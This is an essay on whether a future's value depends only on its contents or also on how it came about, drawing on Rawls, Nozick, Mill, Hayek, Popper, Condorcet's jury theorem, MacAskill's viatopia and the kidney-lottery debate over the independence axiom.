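# Process and outcome in the value of the future

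## What does it mean to value a future for its process?

People judging possible futures usually ask what those futures contain, such as how well lives go, how much the inhabitants know and what beauty there is. They can also ask how a future comes about. A civilisation may reach its institutions and values through its own arguments, customs and politics, or an outside power may choose them for it. On the *outcome view*, a future's value depends only on what it contains. On the *process view*, how a future came about also matters in itself to the future's value or justification.

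The question concerns both longtermism and political philosophy, two literatures that have had little to do with each other. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is among the main moral priorities of our time. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, observe that longtermists tend to argue from how much good an action does. Political philosophers focus more on justice and legitimacy, and have written almost nothing about the very long run.

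### The matched futures

The *matched futures* are two imagined societies that are identical from the year 2500 on, with the same people living the same, equally good lives. They differ only before that date. In one, the population argued for two centuries about how to live, tried several constitutions, dropped most of them and settled on the one it has. In the other, a benevolent ruler worked out the same arrangement alone and put it in place without asking anybody. The years before 2500 held equal amounts of happiness and misery in both. The case is artificial, since such different histories would be very unlikely to lead to the births of the same people, but it isolates the disagreement because anyone who thinks the first future is better must have a reason other than its contents.

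The method resembles a test that G. E. Moore proposed in 1903, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Moore proposed finding out whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. He used the test to argue against the idea that only pleasure counts, since he thought it absurd to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. But the test is biased against valuing a future for its process, because a future in absolute isolation has no past, which excludes any value that came from its past. The matched futures include the past and keep everything else the same.

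The populations' beliefs about their own history confound this comparison. If the two populations lead exactly the same lives, they also have the same beliefs. Suppose both believe that their ancestors chose their constitution. Then somebody has deceived the second population, and a person who holds the outcome view has a good reason to prefer the first future, because many philosophers count true belief among the good things a life can contain. William Frankena's list of such goods, reproduced in the same encyclopedia entry, includes both truth and knowledge.

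So the case needs a second version, in which everyone knows what happened. This removes the deception but creates another problem. One population can now take pride in its past, while the other has to live with knowing that a ruler decided for it. Their lives no longer feel the same, so one has to stipulate that they are equally good (perhaps the second population has some compensating satisfaction), and readers may not quite believe this. One could also suppose that the records burned and that nobody in either society has any opinion about where its institutions came from. That solves both problems, but then the process doesn't matter to anyone who lives with its result.

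### Five claims

"Process matters" can mean at least five things, and a person may accept some of them and reject the others:

1. A good process is evidence of a good outcome.
2. A good process causes a good outcome.
3. A good process has final value: it is worth having for its own sake, or it makes the future that comes from it worth more for its own sake.
4. A good process makes it permissible to bring an outcome about, whatever the outcome's value.
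5. The process fixes what counts as good in the first place.

A process that is evidence of a good future usually also helps cause it, but not always. Imagine that only rich and peaceful societies hold long public debates, and that their futures are good entirely because of their wealth and peace. Debates would then be a reliable sign of a good future, but starting one in a poor and violent society would achieve nothing. On the stronger, causal claim, debate makes the future better because people find and correct mistakes by arguing. Schmidt and Barrett apply this claim to the long term. Because nobody can predict what institutions the distant future will need, they suggest that it may be better to build institutions that are good at improving themselves, through experiment and learning, than to aim at a blueprint. They also worry, separately, about *lock-in*, the fixing of values or institutions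 so firmly that later people cannot revise them. New technology, such as AI-driven surveillance or life extension, might let a dictator hold on to power for a very long time. They conclude that if lock-in does come, it is crucial to have good institutions and values in place when it happens.

A defender of the outcome view can accept all of this and still value open debate highly for its *instrumental value*, the value a thing has because of what it brings about. But instrumental value gives no reason to prefer either of the matched futures, because their results are equal by stipulation. Someone who still prefers the first future may have stopped believing the stipulation. Most people have learned to distrust benevolent rulers, and it is hard to set that distrust aside for a thought experiment.

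### Value for its own sake

*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, whether or not it leads to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry introduces the idea with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something is simply good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that.

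Moore came to hold that final value depends only on a thing's internal properties, the ones it would keep in isolation. If he was right, the matched futures must have the same final value, because they differ only in their relation to something earlier. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 2012, first published in 1983) argues that this view confuses the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A thing might therefore be good as an end and owe its goodness to something outside itself.

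Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, think Korsgaard's argument for this conclusion fails, but they defend the conclusion itself with examples. People value an original painting above a perfect copy because of its causal link to the artist. Some value a wilderness because no human has touched it. Princess Diana's dress is valuable because it was hers. An obvious objection is that the dress is only a means to an indirect connection with someone the owner admires. They reply that the wish for a connection may well explain how people came to value the dress, but that this doesn't mean people value it merely as a means.

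If this is correct, a future could have final value partly because of its origin. The examples show only that the position is coherent. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen deliberately leave open whether any particular valuation of this sort is sensible, and a person may agree with them about paintings without thinking the same is true of constitutions.

A defender of the outcome view can accept much of this, as long as the process goes on inside the future. Frankena's list also includes freedom, cooperation and self-expression. A society that spends its days deciding things together contains those goods, and they count like any other contents. The outcome view does rule out the narrower claim that the same contents could be worth more or less because of what happened before they began.

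### The good and the right

The claims so far concern how good a future is, which is a separate question from whether anyone may bring it about. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, treats the right and the good as the two main concepts of ethics and sorts moral theories by how they connect them. Teleological theories connect them in the simplest way. They define the good without mentioning right and wrong, then define the right as whatever produces the most good. Classical utilitarianism, with satisfaction as the good, is the standard example. Other theories allow that an act can produce the most good and still be wrong. Schmidt and Barrett use "choiceworthiness" for the verdict that takes into account every moral consideration, including both value and duty.

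With that distinction in hand one can say that the matched futures are equally good and that the benevolent ruler nevertheless wronged people. Rawls has an everyday case with the same shape. Suppose that barring certain groups from important offices would make everyone better off, including the groups it shut out. Rawls says that those people would still be right to feel unjustly treated. (The case is not a pure one, because he adds that they miss out on the self-realisation that comes with skilled public work, and that is a loss in their lives.)

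A person can hold both the outcome view, which is about how good futures are, and claim 4, which is a process view about which futures people may bring about. They have to reject claim 4 only if they also accept the teleological principle, that the right act is always the one with the best result. Much apparent disagreement about process may arise because one party is talking about which future is better and the other about what the ruler was entitled to do.

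Political philosophers usually discuss such entitlement as *legitimacy*, the standing of a process to settle a question for those it binds, as distinct from the quality of its result. Sociologists often use the word to mean *perceived legitimacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its subjects have a certain faith in it, whether from tradition, a ruler's charisma or trust in its legality. Perceived legitimacy can differ greatly from legitimacy in the philosophers' sense. In the deceived version of the matched futures, both populations have the same faith in their constitution, but one population's faith rests on a lie. Even when the truth is known, a few generations of habit might make the ruler's constitution legitimate in Weber's sense.

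Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently good result can make a decision legitimate by itself. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, give the example of a majority that votes to take education and health insurance away from a minority. The decision may be legitimate on a procedural theory, because a vote produced it, but it cannot be on a substantive theory, because of its result. The ruler's constitution is the reverse case, a good result reached by a bad procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just the order may be, while Rawls, in his later work, held that just political institutions are always legitimate. If the ruler's constitution is just, it can still be illegitimate on Pettit's account but not on Rawls's.

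### Rawls on procedures and results

Claim 5 is the most radical, and the easiest to mistake for claim 3. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a way to separate the two by distinguishing the features that make a thing valuable from the grounds on which those features count. In chess, the position of the pieces makes a move legal, but it does so because of the conventions of the game, which are not part of the position. Claim 3 treats a future's history as one of the features that make it good, like the position of a piece, while claim 5 treats the process as more like the conventions, which determine which features count.

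One version of claim 5 is compatible with the outcome view. John Stuart Mill, as Rawls reads him, held that one activity is better than another if people who are capable of both, and have tried both in conditions of freedom, prefer it. This standard comes from a procedure of choosing, but once it is known, a ruler could in principle find the answer and impose it, and the result would be just as good. Claim 5 conflicts with the outcome view only when there is no answer unless the procedure takes place.

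Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice show where that happens. *Perfect procedural justice* requires a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to reach that result. For example, several people want to share a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and takes the last slice after the others have chosen. The cutter makes the slices equal to get as large a slice as he can. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if they exist at all, where much is at stake.

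In *imperfect procedural justice*, the independent standard remains, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. People can recognise this as a miscarriage of justice because the standard is separate from the trial.

In *pure procedural justice* there is no independent standard. Rawls's example is gambling. If people enter a series of fair bets voluntarily, each bet has an expected gain of zero and nobody cheats, then the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it is. He adds a condition that matters a great deal here: the players must really make the bets. Almost any distribution *could* have come out of fair gambling, so if that were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. A thief who takes exactly the sum he might have won has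 not won it. (Robert Nozick later built a theory of property on historical principles of this general kind.)

If a civilisation's choice of its future resembles the gambling case, the ruler is in the thief's position. He cannot justify installing a constitution by showing that the people would have argued their way to it, because they did not. But the comparison is strained. Gamblers agree to play, whereas most of the people who will live in a future had no part in choosing it. Rawls also insists that a fair procedure needs fair background conditions, and no civilisation's history has been free of conquest and exclusion. Above all, it is very hard to believe that there is no independent standard for futures, since a future full of torment would be bad even if everybody had voted for it.

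The case of the matched futures presupposes such a standard, because it stipulates that the lives in them are equally good. Someone who applied the pure model at every level would reject the question. Rawls takes a position close to this on distributive justice. He says there is no answer to whether one distribution of a stock of goods is better than another without information about the system of cooperation that produced the goods.

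On the outcome view, the trial is the better model. Rawls classifies utilitarianism this way because utilitarians have a standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and regard institutions as more or less imperfect means of meeting it. A benevolent ruler who reliably met it would be like an infallible judge, and it would be odd to regret the lack of a jury except on grounds of right. Rawls puts ordinary politics in the same class, but with his principles of justice as the standard for good legislation. Since no constitution can guarantee legislation that meets this standard, the political process is imperfect procedural justice at best.

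He then makes an exception that may fit a civilisation better than any of the three models. His principles often fail to pick out a single answer, and several constitutions or economic policies may satisfy them equally well. Within that range he relies on what he calls quasi-pure procedural justice: a law is just if it lies within the range and a legislature with proper authority has enacted it. Applied to whole futures, this would mean that some are bad however people arrive at them, and that only an actual choice can make one of the acceptable futures the right one for a given civilisation. The benevolent ruler's constitution would fall within the acceptable range but would lack that choice. Rawls was writing about the justice of laws, and extending his idea to the value of futures needs an argument that he does not supply. The width of the range would also matter a great deal, because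 a choice among only a handful of acceptable futures settles little, while a wider range means that the ruler has taken more of the decision away from other people.

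## Is a good process valuable only for its results?

Defenders of the outcome view can explain why people care about process without giving it any final value. Nobody knows which future is best, and a ruler's mistakes will last if nobody can challenge them. A population that argues and tries things out will also make mistakes, but it has a better chance of noticing and correcting them.

How good this argument is depends on how such processes find mistakes. John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper gave quite different answers.

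### Experiments, prices and reforms

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people should be free to try different "experiments of living" as long as they don't harm others. He admits that few people's experiments would improve on existing practice, but those few matter a great deal because others can see the results and copy them. He grants that custom is evidence of what earlier generations learned. But those generations may have had too little experience, or misread it, and a custom that suited them may not suit everyone now. People who follow custom only because it is custom also get no practice at judging, which presumably makes them worse at noticing when a custom has gone wrong.

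His cautionary example is China. He says that sages gave the country unusually good customs early on, its institutions instilled them in everyone, and improvement then stopped for thousands of years. In his account, Europe kept improving because its peoples took different paths, mostly failed to force each other onto the same one, and eventually borrowed what worked. This is poor history, but the China he imagines is a useful example because it closely resembles what the benevolent ruler in the matched futures would leave behind if he got things roughly right and nobody could revise them.

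Mill only partly supports the outcome view. He also says that a person's own way of life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. A defender of the outcome view can accommodate some of this by counting individuality as part of what makes a life go well, as the title of Mill's chapter does.

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the useful knowledge people already have concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. A central planner can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

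Prices solve part of the problem. Suppose that a tin mine closes, or that someone finds a new use for tin. Either way tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then economise or switch to substitutes, the substitutes become dearer, and the users of the substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of them know what happened to the tin. Each responds to a price, and between them they do roughly what a planner with complete information would have ordered. Hayek concedes that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution, so the market's advantage is that no such mind exists. (A price also registers only the wants of people with money to spend, so a market can coordinate everyone's plans very well and still leave many people poor.)

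Hayek later extended the argument from means to ends. *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an excerpt from his book *The Constitution of Liberty* reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education, describes a hypothetical society that permits only actions that the best available knowledge supports. In time its members might be able to predict the result of everything they did. They would have no failures or disappointments, but they would have stopped learning, because nothing they did would surprise them. Hayek thinks a society avoids this by letting people try things that the majority sees no point in. Since nobody can tell beforehand who will make good use of a freedom, the only way to make sure that person has it is to give it to everybody.

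Popper's mechanism is closer to a controlled experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he contrasted "utopian" social engineering, which remodels a whole society on a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time to deal with a definite problem such as unemployment. Reformers who change one thing can see what it did and adjust it, but if they change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which effect. Remodeling a whole society also takes a great deal of power, and rulers with that much power tend to suppress the criticism that would have shown them the plan was failing.

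Popper valued democracy purely for its results. He defended elections because they let people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He didn't think participation had any value in itself, or that the majority was usually right.

Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian experiments is hard to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political books in the 1930s and 1940s. They now look like a clear case of the utopian kind. If Popper could misclassify them while they were going on, other people can't expect to do much better with the large reforms of their own day.

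All three mechanisms depend on some sign that something has gone wrong. Tin users see the price rise, and Popper's reformers can count the unemployed. It is much less clear what would show that a whole society had the wrong values. Hayek suggests that groups with "wrong" beliefs eventually decline, but he puts "wrong" in quotation marks himself and warns against inferring what our values ought to be from the fact that evolution produced them. Decline is also an unreliable sign, because a cruel society may outlast a kind one. So the error-correction argument is strongest for choices of means, where failures are visible, and weaker for choices of ends, and choosing a future is largely a choice of ends.

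### Condorcet's jury theorem

For voting, one can put numbers on the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the first such result to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, in 1785. There is a question with two possible answers, one of them right, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. If the number of voters *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

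$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, about 17%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

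If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority of 101 right about 16% of the time, so asking one person at random would be better. Adding voters magnifies whatever tendency they already have. Voters may well do worse than chance on a question where they share an interest in the wrong answer, such as how much they owe to people who haven't been born.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble, most obviously because voters may share a culture. Suppose the 101 voters get all their opinions from three newspapers, each independently right 55% of the time, and no newspaper is read by a majority of the voters. Then there are in effect only three voters, and the majority is right 57% of the time instead of 84%.

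Culture may also make some questions easy and others hard for everybody. Suppose that people's upbringing helps them on half the questions, so that each person is right 65% of the time. On the other half it misleads them, and each is right 45% of the time. Apart from this common influence, they judge independently. A single voter is still right 55% of the time on average, but the majority is right far less often than Condorcet's formula predicts.

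| Number of voters | Independent, each right 55% | Independent, each right 45% | Shared culture, 65% on half the questions and 45% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

In the last column, 1,001 voters do worse than one. They are almost certain to be right where their culture helps them and wrong where it misleads them, and adding more voters does not change that.

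Real voters are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that people "notoriously" violate the independence assumption, and that this assumption leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a different theorem, using premises they consider defensible, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Those premises must exclude a culture as misleading as the one in the table. In a later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that voters' independence is in tension with their competence. This might happen because people become better informed by going to school and reading the same evidence, and both make their errors more alike. Mill complained in 1859 that the English increasingly read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes and fears, and he listed the spread of education among the causes.

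This is awkward for anyone using the theorem to defend a civilisation's right to choose its own future. The choice is the civilisation's own because it comes out of a shared culture, but that culture also leads its members to make the same mistakes. If the only aim is to find errors, outside critics may help more than another million voters from inside. On the outcome view, it might even be best for outsiders to step in. Mill, who describes China as stationary, says that if its people are ever to improve further, "it must be by foreigners".

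The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption and note that it goes with an outcome-based conception of democracy. In Rawls's terms, voting in Condorcet's model is a case of imperfect procedural justice, like a criminal trial. Someone who thinks that the vote itself makes the result right cannot use the theorem to defend voting.

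### The long reflection and viatopia

Some longtermists have applied the error-correction argument to humanity as a whole. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the most flourishing society would be. People would put off irreversible choices until they had a better idea of what to choose. A practical difficulty is that keeping the world stable for that long would take powerful institutions, which somebody would have to choose before the reflection was over.

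MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education. Teenagers who don't know what they want to do in life can still know that a good education will keep their options open. His immediate concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He thinks companies are racing to build it while almost nobody has a positive account of what should come afterwards.

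MacAskill contrasts viatopianism with two other approaches. Utopianism means trying to work out the ideal society and aiming for it. He says that each generation has been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and that its descendants found its mistakes obvious, so we should expect our descendants to find our utopias abhorrent. Protopianism, a word he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one by one without any larger picture of where society should go. MacAskill identifies it with Popper's piecemeal engineering. He sees a lot in its favour but thinks it would fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and people would have to decide which mattered most. For example, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for wisdom and security.

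To say what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who called the things that rational people want whatever else they want "primary goods". *Societal primary goods* are the equivalent for a whole society, useful whatever future its people are aiming for. His provisional list is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that destroys value
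- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A protopian would want nearly all of these too, so the two approaches probably differ more in how they would rank their recommendations than in what they recommend. MacAskill's separate list of conditions for steering well is more distinctive. A society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, give people the means and the motivation to reflect on their values, arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This last condition is in tension with the first, because a society that protects its procedures from being overturned closes off futures in which people would have wanted different ones.

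MacAskill's idea of viatopia is fully compatible with the outcome view, since whether a society counts as a viatopia depends on where it is heading. A country with free debate and fair elections is not a viatopia if it is drifting towards a mediocre future. A dictatorship on course for a near-best future would satisfy the definition, although MacAskill's list suggests he doesn't expect any dictatorship to be on that course. In practice, the idea may still recommend the same institutions as a defence of process would, and much of it sounds like one.

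### Would reflection find the right values?

If open reflection is worth having because it leads to good futures, its value depends on whether it does. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that it does. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to agree on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value available, so near-agreement would not be enough.

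Wide agreement that health, wealth and autonomy are good is a weak reason for optimism, because these things are useful for almost any purpose and so people with very different ultimate aims all want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters can both support a new hospital. But if technology let them reshape lives completely, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

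Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be.

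Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. Modern people approve of the way values have changed, but that is to be expected, since they got their values from that change. Even where the progress was real, much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist unless somebody decides to create them. Future digital minds might be designed never to complain. This is the problem of the missing signal again, and it matters a great deal for the error-correction argument because it suggests that moral errors may survive any amount of open debate when the victims can't object.

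Better reasoning would help with some disagreements, including those that rest on factual mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to reason about ethics better than any human. But people might ask their AI advisers only how to get what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Their main argument has two cases, depending on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. People might learn it and not care, or, if believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to learn it.

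Suppose there are no such truths, and that what is best for each person to aim at depends on what they would want after reflecting in the way they prefer. People start with different intuitions and ideas about how to reflect, so there is little reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number that nobody has ever had.

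The analogy of the walkers is less persuasive than the rest of the argument because it assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk, which an optimist denies. If good arguments tend to lead towards the truth, the walkers are more like people climbing the same hill from different sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely if there are independent moral truths. Their point about motivation is harder to answer, since many people already believe they ought to give more to charity but don't do so.

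They have some hope for a very good future, and think the most likely route to it is that some people find the right values and then bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a fairly conventional utopia, and a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Bargains like this are much harder when each side wants as much of the universe as it can get. Bargaining can also turn into threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care meet that person's demands. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, but now puts it at 5–10%.

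These doubts don't show that imposing a future would be better. A single ruler's values are no more likely to be right than anyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentrated power among the obstacles to a good bargain, because the correct view is less likely to have a supporter among a handful of people than among billions. They also warn that a majority might ban things that a minority values highly. So the outcome view still favours spreading power widely, because this gives the right values some chance of being considered.

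### When somebody knows the answer

The error-correction argument gives no reason to prefer either of the matched futures, because their results are equal by stipulation. That includes results after 2500, so we can't prefer the first future on the ground that its population has kept a habit of revising its institutions and will be safer if something goes wrong later.

The argument also fails if someone reliably knows which outcome is best. Hayek accepts this in the chapter that FEE reprinted, where he says that if there were omniscient men "there would be little case for liberty". A writer on Econlib (2017), an economics website, objects that he badly overstates the point. The writer argues that even if everyone knew all their future wants and exactly how they would use their freedom, the case for freedom would still be strong, because of what people without it would be subject to. That is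 a fair reply to Hayek, since a ruler who knows what is best for people may not do it. But it doesn't apply to the benevolent ruler, who is assumed to be both well informed and well meaning.

In practice, people would have to test such a ruler's judgement before trusting it, probably by letting others argue with him and checking how his predictions turned out. Until then, a defender of the outcome view would have good reason to keep the debates and elections going. But enough successful tests would remove that reason. Anyone who still objected to letting him decide would have to think that process has some value apart from catching mistakes.

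## Can history change what an outcome is worth?

Anyone who objects to even a well-tested benevolent ruler has to explain how the past can matter when the results are equal. The best-known attempt is about property. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about.

### Historical and end-state principles

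An *end-state principle* judges a distribution only by who has what. A utilitarian who always prefers the larger total of happiness uses one. Under such a principle, Ann having ten and Bob five is as just as Bob having ten and Ann five. Under a *historical principle*, what people did earlier can create entitlements, so two distributions with the same shape, like these, can differ in justice.

Nozick thinks most people already accept some historical principles. To decide whether a prisoner has a fair share of the good things in life, we ask whether he committed a crime. Similarly, a socialist who believes that workers are entitled to what they produce would object to a distribution with the same shape as his ideal one if the owners had the workers' share and the workers had the owners'.

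On Nozick's own theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquire when nobody owns it, and to what someone entitled to it voluntarily transfers to them. A further principle deals with repairing past injustice. Nozick says just steps from a just situation lead to a just situation, much as valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion. But he points out that a conclusion is true if someone *could* have validly deduced it from true premises, even if nobody ever did, while a distribution is just only if people really took just steps to reach it, like the bets in Rawls's gambling case. On the outcome view, a good constitution is like the true conclusion, and a ruler who hits on it by himself has got everything that matters. On the process view, it is more like the gamblers' winnings, which are just only because the bets were really made.

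Nozick's most famous example begins with whatever distribution the reader likes best, perhaps equal shares. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. Over the season, a million people happily buy tickets, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The distribution no longer fits the reader's favourite pattern, but it is hard to see who could complain. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on basketball, and everyone who stayed at home has what they had before. To preserve the original pattern, a government would have to keep stopping people from making such payments or keep taking the money back.

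An egalitarian can reply that the original shares never included an unlimited right to give them away. The people who stayed at home may also have a complaint, since they now live alongside somebody who can outbid them for houses and political influence. The Chamberlain example also doesn't support historical principles in general. Paying people according to their moral merit is a historical principle, because merit depends on past conduct, but Chamberlain's contract would upset that pattern just as it upsets equality. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, finds that Nozick's two categories become at least three, which are hard to distinguish.

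Nozick's conclusion is about justice in holdings. A person could accept all of it and still say that if a thief had brought about the same distribution, the world after the basketball season would be unjust but no worse. This person accepts claim 4, that a good process makes it permissible to bring an outcome about, but rejects claim 3, that a good process adds final value.

The structure of a historical principle does carry over. A defender of the outcome view can't take account of history simply by looking at a longer stretch of time. As Nozick points out, a utilitarian who adds up happiness over many years still has an end-state principle, because he looks at the past only for the happiness in it. The matched futures had equal happiness before 2500, so he has to rank them equally. To rank them differently, he would have to say that what people did before 2500 alters what the later years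 are worth.

He would then face a question that Nozick raises about stolen property, how far back one has to go. The people whom the ruler ignored are dead by 2500. If the ruler's imposing a constitution makes the following century worse, it is unclear whether it still makes the year 5000 worse. Nozick says he knows of no thorough treatment of the question for property, and it is no easier for futures.

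### Diamond's lottery

A different argument from economics applies directly to how good things are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a proof of something close to utilitarianism. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, sets out the assumptions. Each person's preferences among uncertain prospects, and the social ranking of those prospects, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. If everybody is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking places them equally. It follows that social welfare can be expressed as a weighted sum of individual utilities.

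The economist Peter Diamond objected in a short comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967). *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the objection with a donated kidney. Two patients, here called Ann and Bob, need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The doctor can toss a coin or simply give the kidney to Ann.

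| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Most people think that the doctor ought to toss the coin. But one of the axioms, the *independence axiom*, implies that it makes no difference. If two outcomes are equally good, the axiom allows us to swap one for the other inside a gamble without making the gamble any better or worse. Write *A* for Ann getting the kidney and *B* for Bob getting it. The patients' claims are equal, so *A* and *B* are equally good (written *A* ~ *B*). Replacing *B* with *A* in the coin toss gives

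$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}A = A$$

The toss is therefore exactly as good as giving Ann the kidney outright. Comparing the table column by column gives the same result, since the two rows are identical on heads and equally good on tails, so neither option seems better.

Many people conclude that the axiom is wrong for social choices. Bob had a chance under the coin toss, and ranking the possible results one at a time leaves this out. Karni describes a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal to weaken the axiom so that a fair lottery can be better than any of its possible results.

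That would justify the coin toss, but it wouldn't support a preference for the first of the matched futures. If the coin lands heads, Ann has the kidney and Bob doesn't, just as if the doctor had picked her. On Epstein and Segal's view, the prospect was better before the toss, but the results may be equally good. Somebody comparing two societies in 2500 is like somebody looking at Ann and Bob after the coin has landed. Anyone who says the past still matters at that point has to claim that Ann's having the kidney after a fair toss is better than her having it because the doctor picked her.

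Karni's own solution makes fairness part of what individuals want. In his example, Ann's utility from a procedure that gives her the good with probability α is the square root of α, and Bob's is the square root of 1 − α. If the doctor picks either of them outright, the two utilities sum to 1. With a fair coin they sum to 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, so the coin now gives the higher total.

Karni's approach isn't quite what a defender of process wants, because it implies that a fair history matters only if people remember it. Karni borrows an example from Mark Machina about a mother with two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who is going, or toss it in front of them. She may well prefer to toss it in front of them, because a secret toss would look to them like favouritism. Karni builds this into his model by assuming that once a procedure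 is in place, people forget any lottery that selected it, which he calls a "veil of amnesia". So in the version of the matched futures in which the records burned, his approach gives the population's two centuries of argument no weight in the years after 2500.

### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome keeps the axiom and changes the description of the outcomes. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain the idea, if a fair procedure makes a result better, the description of the result should include the procedure, just as we would distinguish between getting something honestly and getting it dishonestly. The table then becomes:

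| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney; Bob had a fair chance | Bob gets the kidney; Ann had a fair chance |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney; Bob had no chance | Ann gets the kidney; Bob had no chance |

Every result in the top row is now better than the one below it, so the axiom no longer implies that the rows are equally good, and the doctor should toss the coin.

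This needs an account of why having no chance is bad for Bob, or at least bad in some other way. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, but a kidney can't be divided. On Sharadin's reading of the theory in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, a chance of getting the kidney is a substitute for getting it, so people with equal claims should have equal chances. If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Bob's, she should have twice his chance.

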